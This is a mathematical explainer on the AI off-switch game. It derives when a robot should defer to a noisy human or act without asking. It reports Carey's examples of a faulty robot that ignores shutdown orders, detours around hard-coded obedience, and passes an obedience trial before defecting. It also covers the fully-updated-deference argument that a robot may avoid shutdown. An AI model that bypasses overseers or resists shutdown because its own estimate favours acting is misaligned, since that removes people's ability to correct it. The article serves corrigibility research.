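In the example with μ = σ = 1, the first term is 0.242 and the second is 0.159 for a rational human. At β = 0.5, both terms are 0.225, so they cancel. At β = 1, the first falls to 0.178 and the second rises to 0.303, because the human overrides the robot nearly twice as often as a rational human would, and her overrides distinguish less well between good and bad plans.

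Theorem 2 covers other smooth policies as well as the Boltzmann formula. Deferring is the best choice exactly when

E[π′(U)] > (|μ|/σ²)Pr(C).

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the average slope has to be positive for the robot to defer. This means the robot should never defer to someone who, on average over the robot's belief, becomes less likely to allow a plan as the plan gets better.

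### Why the average slope can rise with noise

For a normal belief and a Boltzmann human, noise increases the second term by making the human override the robot more often. If μ is not 0, Pr(C) rises steadily with β toward 1/2. But noise doesn't always shrink the first term, even though it makes her less rational and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that E[π′(U)] can be seen "loosely as a measurement" of her rationality. So we can't establish the main result just by arguing that noise shrinks the first term and increases the second.

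Suppose the robot is confident that its plan is good, with μ = 3 and σ = 1:

| Choice noise β | First term (gain) | Second term (loss) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0040 | +0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.208 | −0.148 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.581 | −0.506 |
| infinity | 0 | 1.500 | −1.500 |

Since σ = 1, the first term is E[π′(U)]. It is more than 13 times as large at β = 1 as near β = 0, although the human is much less reliable at β = 1. It is even larger at β = 2, then falls back toward 0 at larger β.

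The average slope depends on both the human's policy and which values of U the robot considers likely. When the human is almost perfectly rational, π(U) rises from near 0 to near 1 within a narrow band around U = 0. This robot assigns very little probability to that band, so the steep part of the curve barely affects the average. More noise makes the curve less steep but spreads the rise over a wider range, including values of U that the robot considers likely.

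For a Boltzmann human, the slope also has an exact formula, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to interpret it:

E[π′(U)] = E[π(U)(1 − π(U))]/β.

The quantity π(1 − π) is the variance of her yes-or-no choice. It is close to 0 when she is nearly certain to allow or veto the plan, and largest, at 1/4, when she is equally likely to do either. As β rises, her choices become less predictable, which raises the average of π(1 − π) when μ = 3, but dividing by a larger β has the opposite effect. For this robot, the increase in the average outweighs the division by β at low noise but not at high noise.

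A higher first term in this case doesn't mean that the human has become more useful. Under this belief, a rational human would veto only 0.13% of plans, all of them harmful. A human with β = 1 vetoes 6.9%. She is more likely to veto a plan worth 1 than a plan worth 4, which raises the covariance between permission and value, but both plans are good and she should allow both. Since only 0.13% of plans are harmful, at least 98% of her vetoes block a plan that would have helped. The second term penalizes these unnecessary vetoes, and it rises much faster than the first.

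The split into two terms explains where Δ comes from but doesn't by itself prove that Δ falls with noise, since both terms can rise together. The derivative of Uπ(U) avoids this problem because it measures the change in the whole value of deferring.

### A robot that is certain

If the robot is certain of U, deferring can't tell it anything. Corollary 1 in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states that deferring is then optimal if and only if the human is rational. With the correct signs, the incentive is

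- Δ = −U(1 − π(U)) if U is positive, because the human may veto a good plan.
- Δ = Uπ(U) if U is negative, because she may allow a bad one.

In both cases, Δ equals −|U| times the probability that she makes the wrong choice. Δ is negative if she can err and 0 if she is sure to choose correctly, in which case deferring ties with the robot's best alternative. A Boltzmann human with any noise can err, so a robot that is certain of a nonzero U always does worse by deferring to her.

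Both the preprint and the conference version of the paper swap these two cases. As printed, Δ would never be negative, and the corollary wouldn't follow. The proof of Theorem 2 also matches each sign of μ with the wrong alternative, though the theorem is correct. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), corrects the first error but repeats the second. It also uses β for the inverse of the noise.

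A robot certain that U = 1 loses 0.119 by deferring at β = 0.5 and 0.269 at β = 1. The robot in the worked example also expects the plan to be worth 1, but with σ = 1 it breaks even at β = 0.5 and loses only 0.125 at β = 1. The certain robot expects no benefit from the human's vetoes, because it is sure there is no harm for her to prevent.

Corollary 1 gives only the sign of Δ, and its size can be very small. If the human makes the wrong choice about a plan worth 1 once in a million times, a robot certain of U should bypass her to gain a millionth of a unit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the game could be extended by adding a penalty for disabling the off switch. Since the loss from deferring to a Boltzmann human is at most about 0.28β, any larger penalty would make a robot with a good plan defer, even one certain of U.

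Certainty about U also requires more than knowing what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know her preferences exactly and still lack a crucial fact that she knows. For example, Rob might know Alice's taste in hotels perfectly but not know that her trip has been cancelled. Rob would then be wrong to be certain about the booking's value, and Alice's veto could still prevent a loss.

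*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* similarly finds that, in its own version of the game, a robot facing a boundedly rational human must be uncertain or it will disable its off switch. It concludes that developers should not build AI systems on machine-learning models that fail to account for uncertainty. That advice is reasonable, but uncertainty is necessary for deference, not sufficient. In the worked example, the robot thinks its plan has a 16% chance of doing harm, yet at β = 1 it still does better to act without asking.

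Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find Corollary 1 unsurprising. They argue that a robot that knows U exactly can choose as well as the human can, so it should take steps to prevent any mistakes it expects her to make. This is good for her only if the robot's certainty is justified. A robot that is certain but wrong calculates the same negative Δ and bypasses the person who could have corrected it. Wängberg and colleagues likewise warn that a robot too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let her switch it off.

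## The exact noise level at which deferring stops paying

Wängberg and colleagues describe the robot's choice as a comparison between its confidence that it will decide correctly and its confidence that the human will. When the plan has only two possible values, this comparison reduces to a one-line formula. Making the same comparison for each possible size of U explains the threshold for a normally distributed belief.

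### A plan with two possible values

Suppose a plan is worth either +v or −v to the human, and the robot assigns probability p > 1/2 to +v. Acting has expected value pv − (1 − p)v, or (2p − 1)v. This is positive, so the robot's best alternative to deferring is to act.

If the robot defers, the human allows a good plan with probability π(v) and a bad one with probability π(−v). Under the Boltzmann formula, π(−v) = 1 − π(v), so deferring is worth

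pπ(v)v − (1 − p)(1 − π(v))v = (π(v) + p − 1)v.

Subtracting the value of acting gives

Δ = v(π(v) − p).

Here π(v) is the probability that the human makes the right choice. A robot that acts without deferring is right whenever the plan is good, which has probability p. The robot therefore does better by deferring if the human is more likely to be right than it is. With v = 10 and p = 0.9, deferring to a human who is right 95% of the time gains 0.5, and deferring to one who is right 80% of the time loses 1.

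A Boltzmann human's odds of choosing correctly are exp(v/β) to 1, and the robot's odds of being right are p/(1 − p) to 1. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the threshold:

β* = v/ln(p/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9 the robot's odds are 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.197, so β* = 0.455v.

| Robot's confidence p | Odds that the plan is good | Threshold β* |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.47v |
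| 75% | 3 to 1 | 0.91v |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.455v |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 0.218v |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 0.145v |

The threshold β* falls slowly once the robot is confident. Raising the robot's confidence from 90% to 99.9% makes it a hundred times less likely to be wrong, but β* falls by only about two thirds. A Boltzmann human's accuracy is very sensitive to β when the stakes are several times larger than β, so a modest reduction in her noise is enough to offset the robot's extra confidence.

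Machine-learning researchers use the same rule in a problem called learning to defer, in which a classifier can label a case itself or pass it to an expert. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), the classifier should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's own top label. The paper extends a 2020 result by Mozannar and Sontag, which assumed fixed expert reliability, to experts who get better or worse over time. If an expert's accuracy on some kind of case drops below the classifier's confidence, the classifier should start labeling those cases itself.

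That rule compares only probabilities because every error counts equally. Probabilities are also enough in the two-valued example, where every wrong choice loses the same amount, v. Under a normal belief, some mistakes lose far more than others, so it isn't obvious that comparing probabilities should still work.

### The threshold for a normal belief

Agrawal and colleagues proved the result for a robot with a normal belief and a Boltzmann-rational human. If σ and β are both positive, deferring is at least as good as acting and self-shutdown exactly when

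|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When the two sides are equal, Δ is 0 and deferring ties with the best alternative. Solving for β gives the deference threshold:

β* = σ²/(2|μ|).

If μ = 0, the condition holds at every noise level, which matches the earlier finding that such a robot has no threshold.

For μ = σ = 1, the formula gives β* = 0.5, the noise level at which Δ reached zero in the previous section's worked example. The more confident robot, with μ = 3 and σ = 1, has a threshold of 1/6. At that noise level, a human makes the wrong choice about a plan worth 1 only 0.25% of the time, yet the robot gains nothing by asking her.

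The formula also applies to the oil company in Bickel's example, which expects a well to be worth $10 million with a standard deviation of $20 million. Suppose the company could leave the decision to a geologist who knows the well's value but chooses with Boltzmann noise. The noise threshold is 400/20, or $20 million. At that level, she would reject a well worth $10 million about 38% of the time, and the company would expect the same return whether it left the decision to her or drilled without asking.

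The theorem also gives a range of μ in which the robot defers. With σ = β = 1, that range is −0.5 to 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a robot that can launch an advertising campaign or ask a marketing manager first. The robot's belief has μ = 0.48 and σ = 1, and the manager has β = 1. Asking is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48, so the robot asks, at least while no other robot is running a campaign. If μ were 0.55, it would launch without asking.

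Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted this boundary in 2017 without giving a formula. They drew Δ as a shaded map, with σ on one axis and β on the other, and marked the points where Δ = 0 with a black line. Their Theorem 2 gives a condition for deferring, but it doesn't isolate β, because the human's noise affects both sides of the condition through the average slope of her policy and the probability that she overrides the robot. The later formula shows that each black line is a parabola, because the threshold grows with the square of σ for a given μ other than 0.

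### The proof by symmetry

In their proof, Agrawal and colleagues rewrite Δ as the average of an odd function, meaning one where f(−x) = −f(x). The average is zero when the distribution is centered on 0, and the center is a simple function of μ, σ and β.

**Reduce the problem to positive μ.** Reversing the sign of every value in the robot's belief leaves Δ unchanged, as the previous section mentioned. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues sets out the proof. Let D be the value of deferring under the original belief, E[Uπ(U)]. Under the reversed belief, each U becomes −U, so the value of deferring is

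E[−Uπ(−U)] = E[−U(1 − π(U))] = D − μ.

If μ is positive, the best alternative to deferring under the original belief is to act, which is worth μ, so Δ = D − μ. Under the reversed belief, the best alternative is self-shutdown, which is worth 0, so Δ is again D − μ. A proof for μ ≥ 0 therefore covers negative means too.

**Write Δ as one average.** When μ ≥ 0, Δ is the value of deferring minus μ:

Δ = E[Uπ(U)] − E[U] = −E[U(1 − π(U))].

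The Boltzmann probability of a veto, 1 − π(U), is 1/(1 + exp(U/β)), so

Δ = −E[U/(1 + exp(U/β))].

**Separate the symmetric part.** Multiplying the top and bottom of the veto probability at U = x by exp(−x/(2β)) gives

1/(1 + exp(x/β)) = exp(−x/(2β))/(exp(x/(2β)) + exp(−x/(2β))).

The denominator on the right has the same value at x and −x. Only the numerator treats good and bad plans differently.

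**Move the numerator into the belief.** Multiplying a normal density by an exponential produces another normal density, apart from a constant factor. The standard deviation stays the same and the mean shifts. If φ(x; μ, σ) is the normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for any number t,

exp(tx)φ(x; μ, σ) = exp(tμ + t²σ²/2)φ(x; μ + tσ², σ).

To check this, add tx to the exponent of the normal density, −(x − μ)²/(2σ²), and complete the square. Here t = −1/(2β), so the mean moves down by σ²/(2β). The new mean is

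m = μ − σ²/(2β).

Let Y be a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation σ. Then

Δ = −K E[W(Y)],

where W(x) = x/(exp(x/(2β)) + exp(−x/(2β))) and K is the positive constant exp(−μ/(2β) + σ²/(8β²)). Since K is positive, it affects the size of Δ but not its sign.

W is odd, which means W(−x) = −W(x), and W(x) is positive when x is positive. If m = 0, Y is equally likely to be near x or −x, so the positive and negative values of W cancel and Δ is 0. If m is positive, the density of Y is higher at each positive x than at −x. The positive values of W then outweigh the negative ones, so E[W(Y)] is positive and Δ is negative. If m is negative, the reverse holds and Δ is positive.

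So Δ is zero exactly when μ = σ²/(2β), and the robot gains by deferring when μ is below that level.

In the example with μ = σ = 1, the shifted mean is m = 1 − 1/(2β). At β = 0.25, m is −1 and Δ is +0.059. At β = 0.5, m is 0. At β = 1, m is 0.5 and Δ is −0.125. The integral for Δ has no simple closed form at most noise levels, but its sign depends only on m.

### Why one comparison covers every size of U

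To get an intuition for the formula that the symmetry argument proves, suppose someone tells the robot the size u of U, but not its sign. The robot then knows that U is either +u or −u, so it faces the two-valued problem again. It should defer if the human is more accurate at that size than the robot's own best guess.

To find its confidence that U is +u, the robot compares the heights of its normal belief at the two points. Their ratio is

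exp(−(u − μ)²/(2σ²))/exp(−(u + μ)²/(2σ²)) = exp(2μu/σ²).

These are the robot's odds that the plan is good. Their logarithm, the log-odds, is 2μu/σ². Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1. The robot is more confident that the plan is good when u is large, because under a normal belief with a positive mean, a large benefit is much more likely than an equally large harm.

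The human's odds of choosing correctly at size u are exp(u/β), so her log-odds are u/β. She is more accurate if

u/β > 2μu/σ².

The size u cancels, leaving 1/β > 2μ/σ². For positive μ, this gives the threshold condition β < σ²/(2μ). If the human is more accurate than the robot at one size, she is more accurate at every size, so the robot can decide whether to defer without knowing the size.

With μ = σ = 1, the accuracies are as follows:

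| Size of U | Robot's confidence in the sign | Human's accuracy at β = 0.25 | Human's accuracy at β = 0.5 | Human's accuracy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 98.2% | 88.1% |

The human is more accurate than the robot in every row at β = 0.25 and less accurate in every row at β = 1. At β = 0.5, they are equally accurate at every size.

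This also explains why, in the earlier example, a human who was right 88% of the time about a plan worth 1 only tied with a robot whose best guess was right 84% of the time. The robot's 84% is an average over all sizes of U, while the human's 88% applies only to size 1. If the robot knew that U was either +1 or −1, its best guess would also be right 88% of the time.

Averaging the two-valued formula over all sizes gives a general expression for Δ. Write r(u) for the robot's confidence that U is positive, given that its size is u. For μ ≥ 0,

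Δ = E[|U|(π(|U|) − r(|U|))].

For a normal belief and a Boltzmann human, both sets of log-odds are proportional to u, one from the normal distribution and the other from the Boltzmann rule. The difference π − r therefore has the same sign at every size above 0, so there is no trade-off between small and large plans and the formula for β* is exact. With a differently shaped belief, the human might be more accurate than the robot at some sizes and less accurate at others, and the threshold would then depend on how much each size matters.

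### The veto test

Another way to find the threshold is to ask what the robot would think after a veto. If μ is positive, deferring differs from acting only when the human vetoes the plan. From the first step of the proof, Δ = −E[U(1 − π(U))], and 1 − π(U) is the probability of a veto. So

Δ = −Pr(veto)E[U|veto],

where E[U|veto] is the robot's estimate of the plan's value after learning that the human vetoed it. Deferring is better than acting only if this estimate is negative. In other words, a veto has to change the robot's mind. Suppose the robot could hear the veto and then carry out the plan anyway. If it would still want to do so, it should not have given the human the final decision.

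For μ = σ = 1, the robot's estimate before asking is 1, and a veto changes it as follows:

| Choice noise β | Probability of a veto | Robot's estimate of U after a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | −0.53 |
| 0.25 | 18.1% | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 30.3% | +0.41 |
| infinity | 50% | +1.00 |

Δ is the negative of the product of the last two columns. At β = 1, for instance, 0.303 × 0.41 is about 0.125, so Δ is −0.125.

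A veto from a human with β = 1 still reduces the robot's estimate by more than half, but it isn't strong enough evidence to make the plan look harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot is likely to have a reason to preserve itself, or to switch itself off, if it doesn't treat being switched off as evidence that its estimate was wrong. The veto test shows that a robot can treat a veto as evidence and still have a reason to bypass the human.

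The test also shows when the robot would benefit from being able to overrule her, which it can't do if it defers. Below the threshold, the robot would obey every veto, so it loses nothing by giving up the power to ignore one. Above the threshold, it would ignore every veto, so hearing her choice and keeping the final decision would be better than deferring. It would be no better than acting without asking, though, because the robot would carry out the plan whatever she chose.

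If μ is negative, the robot's best guess is to shut itself down, so permission has to change its mind. The formula becomes

Δ = Pr(permission)E[U|permission],

and deferring is better than self-shutdown only if permission makes the estimate positive. Neither version of the test depends on a normal belief or a Boltzmann human, because both follow from the definition of Δ.

When the robot's belief is normal and a Boltzmann human's noise is at the threshold β*, a veto brings the robot's estimate to 0 and makes values of +u and −u equally likely for every u. Before the veto, the log-odds of +u over −u are 2μu/σ². The veto reduces them by u/β, which is the same amount at β*. Exactly half of the human's vetoes therefore block plans that would have helped her.

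A related check doesn't require anyone to know U. Suppose the robot could ask the human again after a veto, and her second choice had fresh, independent noise. She would repeat exactly half of her vetoes at the threshold, more than half below it, and fewer than half above it. This follows from the same symmetry, since her average probability of allowing the plan is 1/2 when +u and −u are equally likely. The check fails if her errors come from habit, because she would then make the same mistake each time and appear perfectly consistent.

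### Equal error rates at the threshold

The human and the robot are equally accurate at every size of U when β = β*, so their average error rates must also be equal. If μ is positive, a robot acting on its own best guess is wrong whenever U is negative, which happens with probability Φ(−μ/σ). At the threshold, this is also the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, averaged over the robot's belief:

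E[1/(1 + exp(|U|/β*))] = Φ(−|μ|/σ).

The formula uses |μ| because the same argument holds for a robot that would otherwise shut itself down.

The human's average error rate rises steadily with her noise, so it is below the robot's own error rate when β is below β* and above it when β is above β*. As in the two-valued example, the robot should follow whoever is more often right about the sign of U, even though some mistakes matter much more than others.

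For μ = 1, the threshold at three levels of uncertainty is:

| Robot's uncertainty σ | Threshold β* | Human's error rate at β* when U is +1 or −1 | Robot's own error rate, and the human's average error rate at β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.03% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 11.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 37.8% | 30.9% |

In the first row, a human who errs about once in 3,000 choices on a plan worth 1 is only as good as the robot. This standard is less strict than it seems, because her average error rate is 2.3%. Most of her mistakes are on plans worth close to 0, which also account for most of the robot's uncertainty about the sign of U. If the robot knew that U was either +1 or −1, it would be 99.97% sure of the sign, which matches her accuracy on a plan worth 1.

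In the third row, the human's average error rate is lower than her error rate at size 1. When σ = 2, many of the plans the robot considers possible would help or harm her by much more than 1 unit, and she makes fewer mistakes on those.

The human and the robot can have equal error rates but make different mistakes. With μ = σ = 1, a robot that acts without asking errs only by carrying out the 16% of plans that are harmful. At β = 0.5, the human also errs on 16% of all plans, but these consist of about 5% that are harmful and she lets through, and about 11% that would have helped and she blocks. The average loss compared with perfect choice is 0.083 for both, because their error rates are equal for each size of benefit or harm, not just overall.

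### When averages are not enough

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, use a simplified off-switch game that fits this comparison of error rates. A normally distributed belief allows infinitely many values of U, which standard game-solving software can't easily handle. They therefore reduce the game to the probability that the plan is good and the human's average probability of choosing correctly under the robot's belief. If good and bad plans have equal stakes in the simplified game, a robot with a positive μ should defer when the human is more likely to choose correctly than the plan is to be good.

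For a normal belief and a Boltzmann human, the equal-error result proves that this shortcut gives the right decision. Dable-Heath and colleagues instead justify it by arguing that the solution depends only on which outcomes the players prefer, not on how strongly they prefer them, but this isn't true in general. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 9, and the human is right 80% of the time whether the plan is good or bad. A robot that assumes the plan is good would be right more often, 90% of the time. But acting and self-shutdown are both worth 0, while deferring is worth 0.54, because the human would prevent most of the rare, large losses.

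Wängberg and colleagues keep more information. Their main theorem uses five statistics: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's accuracy in each of those two cases. The value of deferring is then the expected gain from good plans she allows, minus the expected loss from bad plans she fails to stop:

Pr(good) × accuracy on good plans × average gain − Pr(bad) × error rate on bad plans × average loss.

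The theorem as printed uses the human's accuracy on bad plans where it should use her error rate, although its proof uses the error rate. The corollary comparing acting with deferring is also wrong as printed, because its condition for acting could never hold. The correct condition is that the good plans she would block are worth more in total than the harm she would prevent. This is the veto test with good and bad plans counted separately.

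With the correction, the theorem gives the right answer for the plan that gains 1 or loses 9. It still needs a further assumption, although Wängberg and colleagues present it as a complete account for any belief and any pattern of human error. Among good plans, the human's accuracy must be unrelated to how good the plan is, and among bad plans, to how bad it is. A Boltzmann human violates this assumption because she errs mostly when little is at stake.

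When μ = σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the human allows 86.6% of good plans and fails to stop 29.2% of bad ones. Good plans are worth 1.288 on average, and bad plans lose 0.525. From these figures, the five-statistic formula gives a value of 0.914 for deferring and a Δ of −0.086, so a robot using it would act without asking. The true value of deferring is 1, and the true Δ is 0. The formula counts each good plan she blocks as a loss of 1.288, but the good plans she blocks are worth only about 0.61 on average.

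## What the robot does past the threshold: act or switch itself off

When the human's noise is above β*, the robot takes the better of its two remaining options. It acts without asking if μ is positive, and switches itself off if μ is negative so that she can't approve a plan it expects to harm her.

### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler on board as a robot that should act. The car only has to drive safely to preschool, so its task is clear and σ is small compared with μ. The toddler's choices are close to random, so β is large. The argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

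Suppose the car's belief about the value of driving on has μ = 10 and σ = 5, which leaves a 2.3% chance that stopping would be better. The threshold σ²/(2|μ|) is then 1.25. A toddler with β = 20 would stop the car on 38% of trips, so deferring to her is worth 6.5, while driving on is worth 10. If she pressed the button, the car's estimate of the trip's value would fall only from 10 to about 9.2.

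In a matching case for self-shutdown, the car expects the trip to be harmful. Suppose it is parked at home during an ice storm with the toddler strapped in, and its belief about setting off has μ = −10 and σ = 5. It could show the parent a green button and let her decide. She would press it 38% of the time, usually when the roads really are dangerous. Deferring is worth −3.5, so the car does better to stay off. A parent with β below 1.25 would be worth asking, because she might know that the heating at home has failed and that the child is better off at school.

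### Why reversing the belief leaves Δ unchanged

The two trips have beliefs of opposite sign, and the toddler is equally noisy in both:

| | Clear day (μ = 10) | Ice storm (μ = −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting | 10 | −10 |
| Value of deferring | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| Value of self-shutdown | 0 | 0 |
| Deferring minus acting | −3.5 | +6.5 |
| Deferring minus self-shutdown | +6.5 | −3.5 |

Δ is the smaller of the values in the last two rows, because deferring has to beat both alternatives. It is −3.5 on both days. The two values swap when the belief changes sign, so the smaller one stays the same. Agrawal and colleagues use this negation symmetry to prove the threshold formula.

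The symmetry holds for any belief with a finite mean, but only if the human's errors are symmetric. For example, if the human approves everything, deferring to her does as well as acting on the clear day but loses the full 10 in the ice storm.

### Why acting is the more serious outcome

The symmetry concerns how much the robot gains or loses by deferring, not how safe the two alternatives are. If the robot switches itself off, the human may lose a good plan, but she still controls what happens next and can usually switch it on again. If it acts without asking, it takes the decision away from her, and she may not be able to reverse the result. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) traces the name "off-switch game" to the idea that a robot that doesn't defer is evading interruption. That description fits acting much better than self-shutdown,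 because a robot that has switched itself off is no longer doing anything the human could interrupt.

Neth borrows an example from Russell in which the robot has a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange. The robot is quite confident that people would accept this and slightly doubts that their answer would reflect what they really want, so it goes ahead without asking. One such decision could be catastrophic, even if the robot defers in almost every other case.

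Acting is also likely to be the more common outcome. A robot that looks for good plans will seldom settle on one with a negative μ, since it can always do nothing instead. If it draws up ten plans, and each is independently as likely to look good as bad, the best one will look bad only once in 1,024 times. μ is negative mainly when someone else suggests the plan, or when the robot gets bad news after choosing it. A robot that picks the best-looking plan also tends to pick one it has overrated, unless its estimates already correct for this.

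### Misjudging the human's noise

If the robot overestimates the human's noise, β, it may bypass her when it should have asked, and if it underestimates β, it may defer when it should have bypassed her. The error changes the robot's choice only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of β*.

When μ = σ = 1, a robot loses at most 0.083 by wrongly acting without deferring, which is the value of Δ for a perfectly rational human, but it loses up to 0.5 by wrongly deferring, which happens if the human chooses by coin flip. A robot that is unsure of β therefore has reason to lean toward acting. If it believes she is either perfectly rational or flipping a coin, it should act if it thinks the chance that she is flipping a coin is more than one in seven.

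When the robot has little idea whether the plan is good, however, bypassing the human has a larger worst-case loss than deferring. At μ = 0.25 and σ = 1, the robot loses 0.286 by bypassing a rational human and 0.125 by deferring to one who decides by coin flip. The two worst-case losses are equal when |μ| is about 0.44σ.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when a robot misjudges a human's noise in a related game, where she gives it a series of orders and it decides whether to follow each one. The optimal robot weighs her orders against its prior belief about her preferences, and a wrong β makes it give them the wrong weight. Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot instead ignores its prior and chooses whichever preferences make her orders most likely, it takes the same actions whatever β it assumes. The drawback is that in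 the off-switch game, such a robot would obey every veto, even the toddler's, because a veto is always more likely for a bad plan than for a good one.

### When the robot's belief is wrong

These gains and losses are all averages over the robot's belief about U. An error in that belief can make them wrong by much more than any error about β would.

Suppose the robot believes that μ = σ = 1, but plans of this kind are really worth −1 on average, with the same spread. Acting then loses 1 on average. The table compares what the robot expects to gain by deferring with what the human would actually gain if it deferred:

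| Choice noise β | Expected gain from deferring instead of acting | Actual gain from deferring instead of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.083 | +1.083 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.000 |
| 1 | −0.125 | +0.875 |
| infinity | −0.500 | +0.500 |

At β = 1, a robot whose belief is reversed acts to save the human 0.125 but leaves her 0.875 worse off than if it had deferred. Even deferring to a coin flip would have halved the damage. A designer who thinks there is more than a 12.5% chance of such a reversal should want the robot to defer to a human with β = 1, even though the robot's own calculation favors acting.

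If the robot shared the designer's doubt, it would include that doubt in its belief and reach the same conclusion. The dangerous errors are the ones the robot doesn't know it could be making. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the things the human cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the robot that followed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err toward including too many features.

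In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the human fully knows. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through several examples in which a programming error corrupts the robot's idea of what is valuable.

In the simplest example, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an option, and the robot correctly assumes that she is almost always right. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. In that case, the robot believes the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, and doesn't consider that this formula could be wrong.

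The faulty robot takes the risky option whatever she recommends, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so she loses 50, which lowers the game's average value by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is −1.05, and she would be better off without the robot.

Carey next adds an off switch. Once the robot has started on the risky option, the human can order it to shut down, for a payoff of 0. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot thinks that continuing is worth 2 or 54, and no order from her could make 0 look better. In the terms of the off-switch game, the robot is certain that U is positive, so it stops deferring if her orders are even slightly noisy. It therefore ignores her order to shut down, even though the order is correct and she rarely makes mistakes.

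Hard-coding obedience does help. If the robot must shut down when ordered, whatever it calculates, the human can recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. She then gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

The hard-coding stops working if the robot can reach its goal without passing through the state where the order applies. The faulty robot then takes the detour, and the 2.5 loss returns. Carey tries two repairs:

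- The designers can give the robot a large reward for shutting down. A sound robot then shuts itself down as well, and the human gets nothing from either.
- They can pay the robot, on shutdown, exactly what it would expect to earn by continuing. This works if the detour has a small cost. If the detour brings a small benefit, for example because the robot can reuse the parts of the switch, the faulty robot takes it.

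Carey assumes the 10% chance of a sign error, and the first result depends on it. With the same payoffs, the robot with no off switch is worth having if that chance is below about 6%. The faulty robot behaves the same way whatever the chance is, and more evidence about θ wouldn't correct its behavior, because it misreads what θ means.

A robot can't always detect errors in its model by checking the model against what people do. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for a trial period and keep obeying if the orders don't fit its model. Carey describes a faulty robot that passes this test. Its software treats a good action and a bad action as the same thing, and it always performs the bad one. During the trial it seems to predict the human's orders perfectly, so it then stops obeying and performs the bad action from then on, which means it never shuts down again if shutting down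 is the good action.

### Good service or a failed safeguard

On one reading of the threshold result, a robot that bypasses the human past β* is serving her correctly. Wängberg and colleagues observe that even a robot designed only to maximize her payoff prefers not to let her decide if it considers her too irrational. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with an accurate model does at least as well as one that obeys every order, and eventually better if the human makes mistakes. In their example, a car should give up control when its owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

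On the other reading, the robot has disabled a safeguard just when it was needed. Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where every other assurance has failed, including those where the robot is wrongly ignoring its operators. A switch that works only if the robot's beliefs are sound can't be relied on in those cases. Neth accepts that bypassing a noisy human can be reasonable if the robot has a reasonable prior, but with a strange prior the same reasoning "can look really bad." The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down a correct reward function, but Neth suspects that a correct prior is just as hard to write down.

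Both sides accept the mathematics and disagree mostly about how far to trust the robot's belief. *The Veto Variable* (2026) names three conditions for deference: well-calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational human, and no other source of the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who proposed the game, share some of the worry about the robot's belief and warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

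A more radical objection is that the robot would eventually stop deferring even if it started out suitably uncertain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that a robot that can learn from people's choices can also learn by watching them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. If its idea of what to learn was wrong from the start, it will then pursue the wrong goal with confidence. A robot that foresees this may avoid shutdown now so that it can act on better information later. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

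The threshold formula illustrates the first part of this argument. With μ fixed at 1, learning that reduces σ from 1 to 0.1 lowers β* from 0.5 to 0.005, so the robot would bypass almost anyone. The one-move game does not cover the second part, because the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

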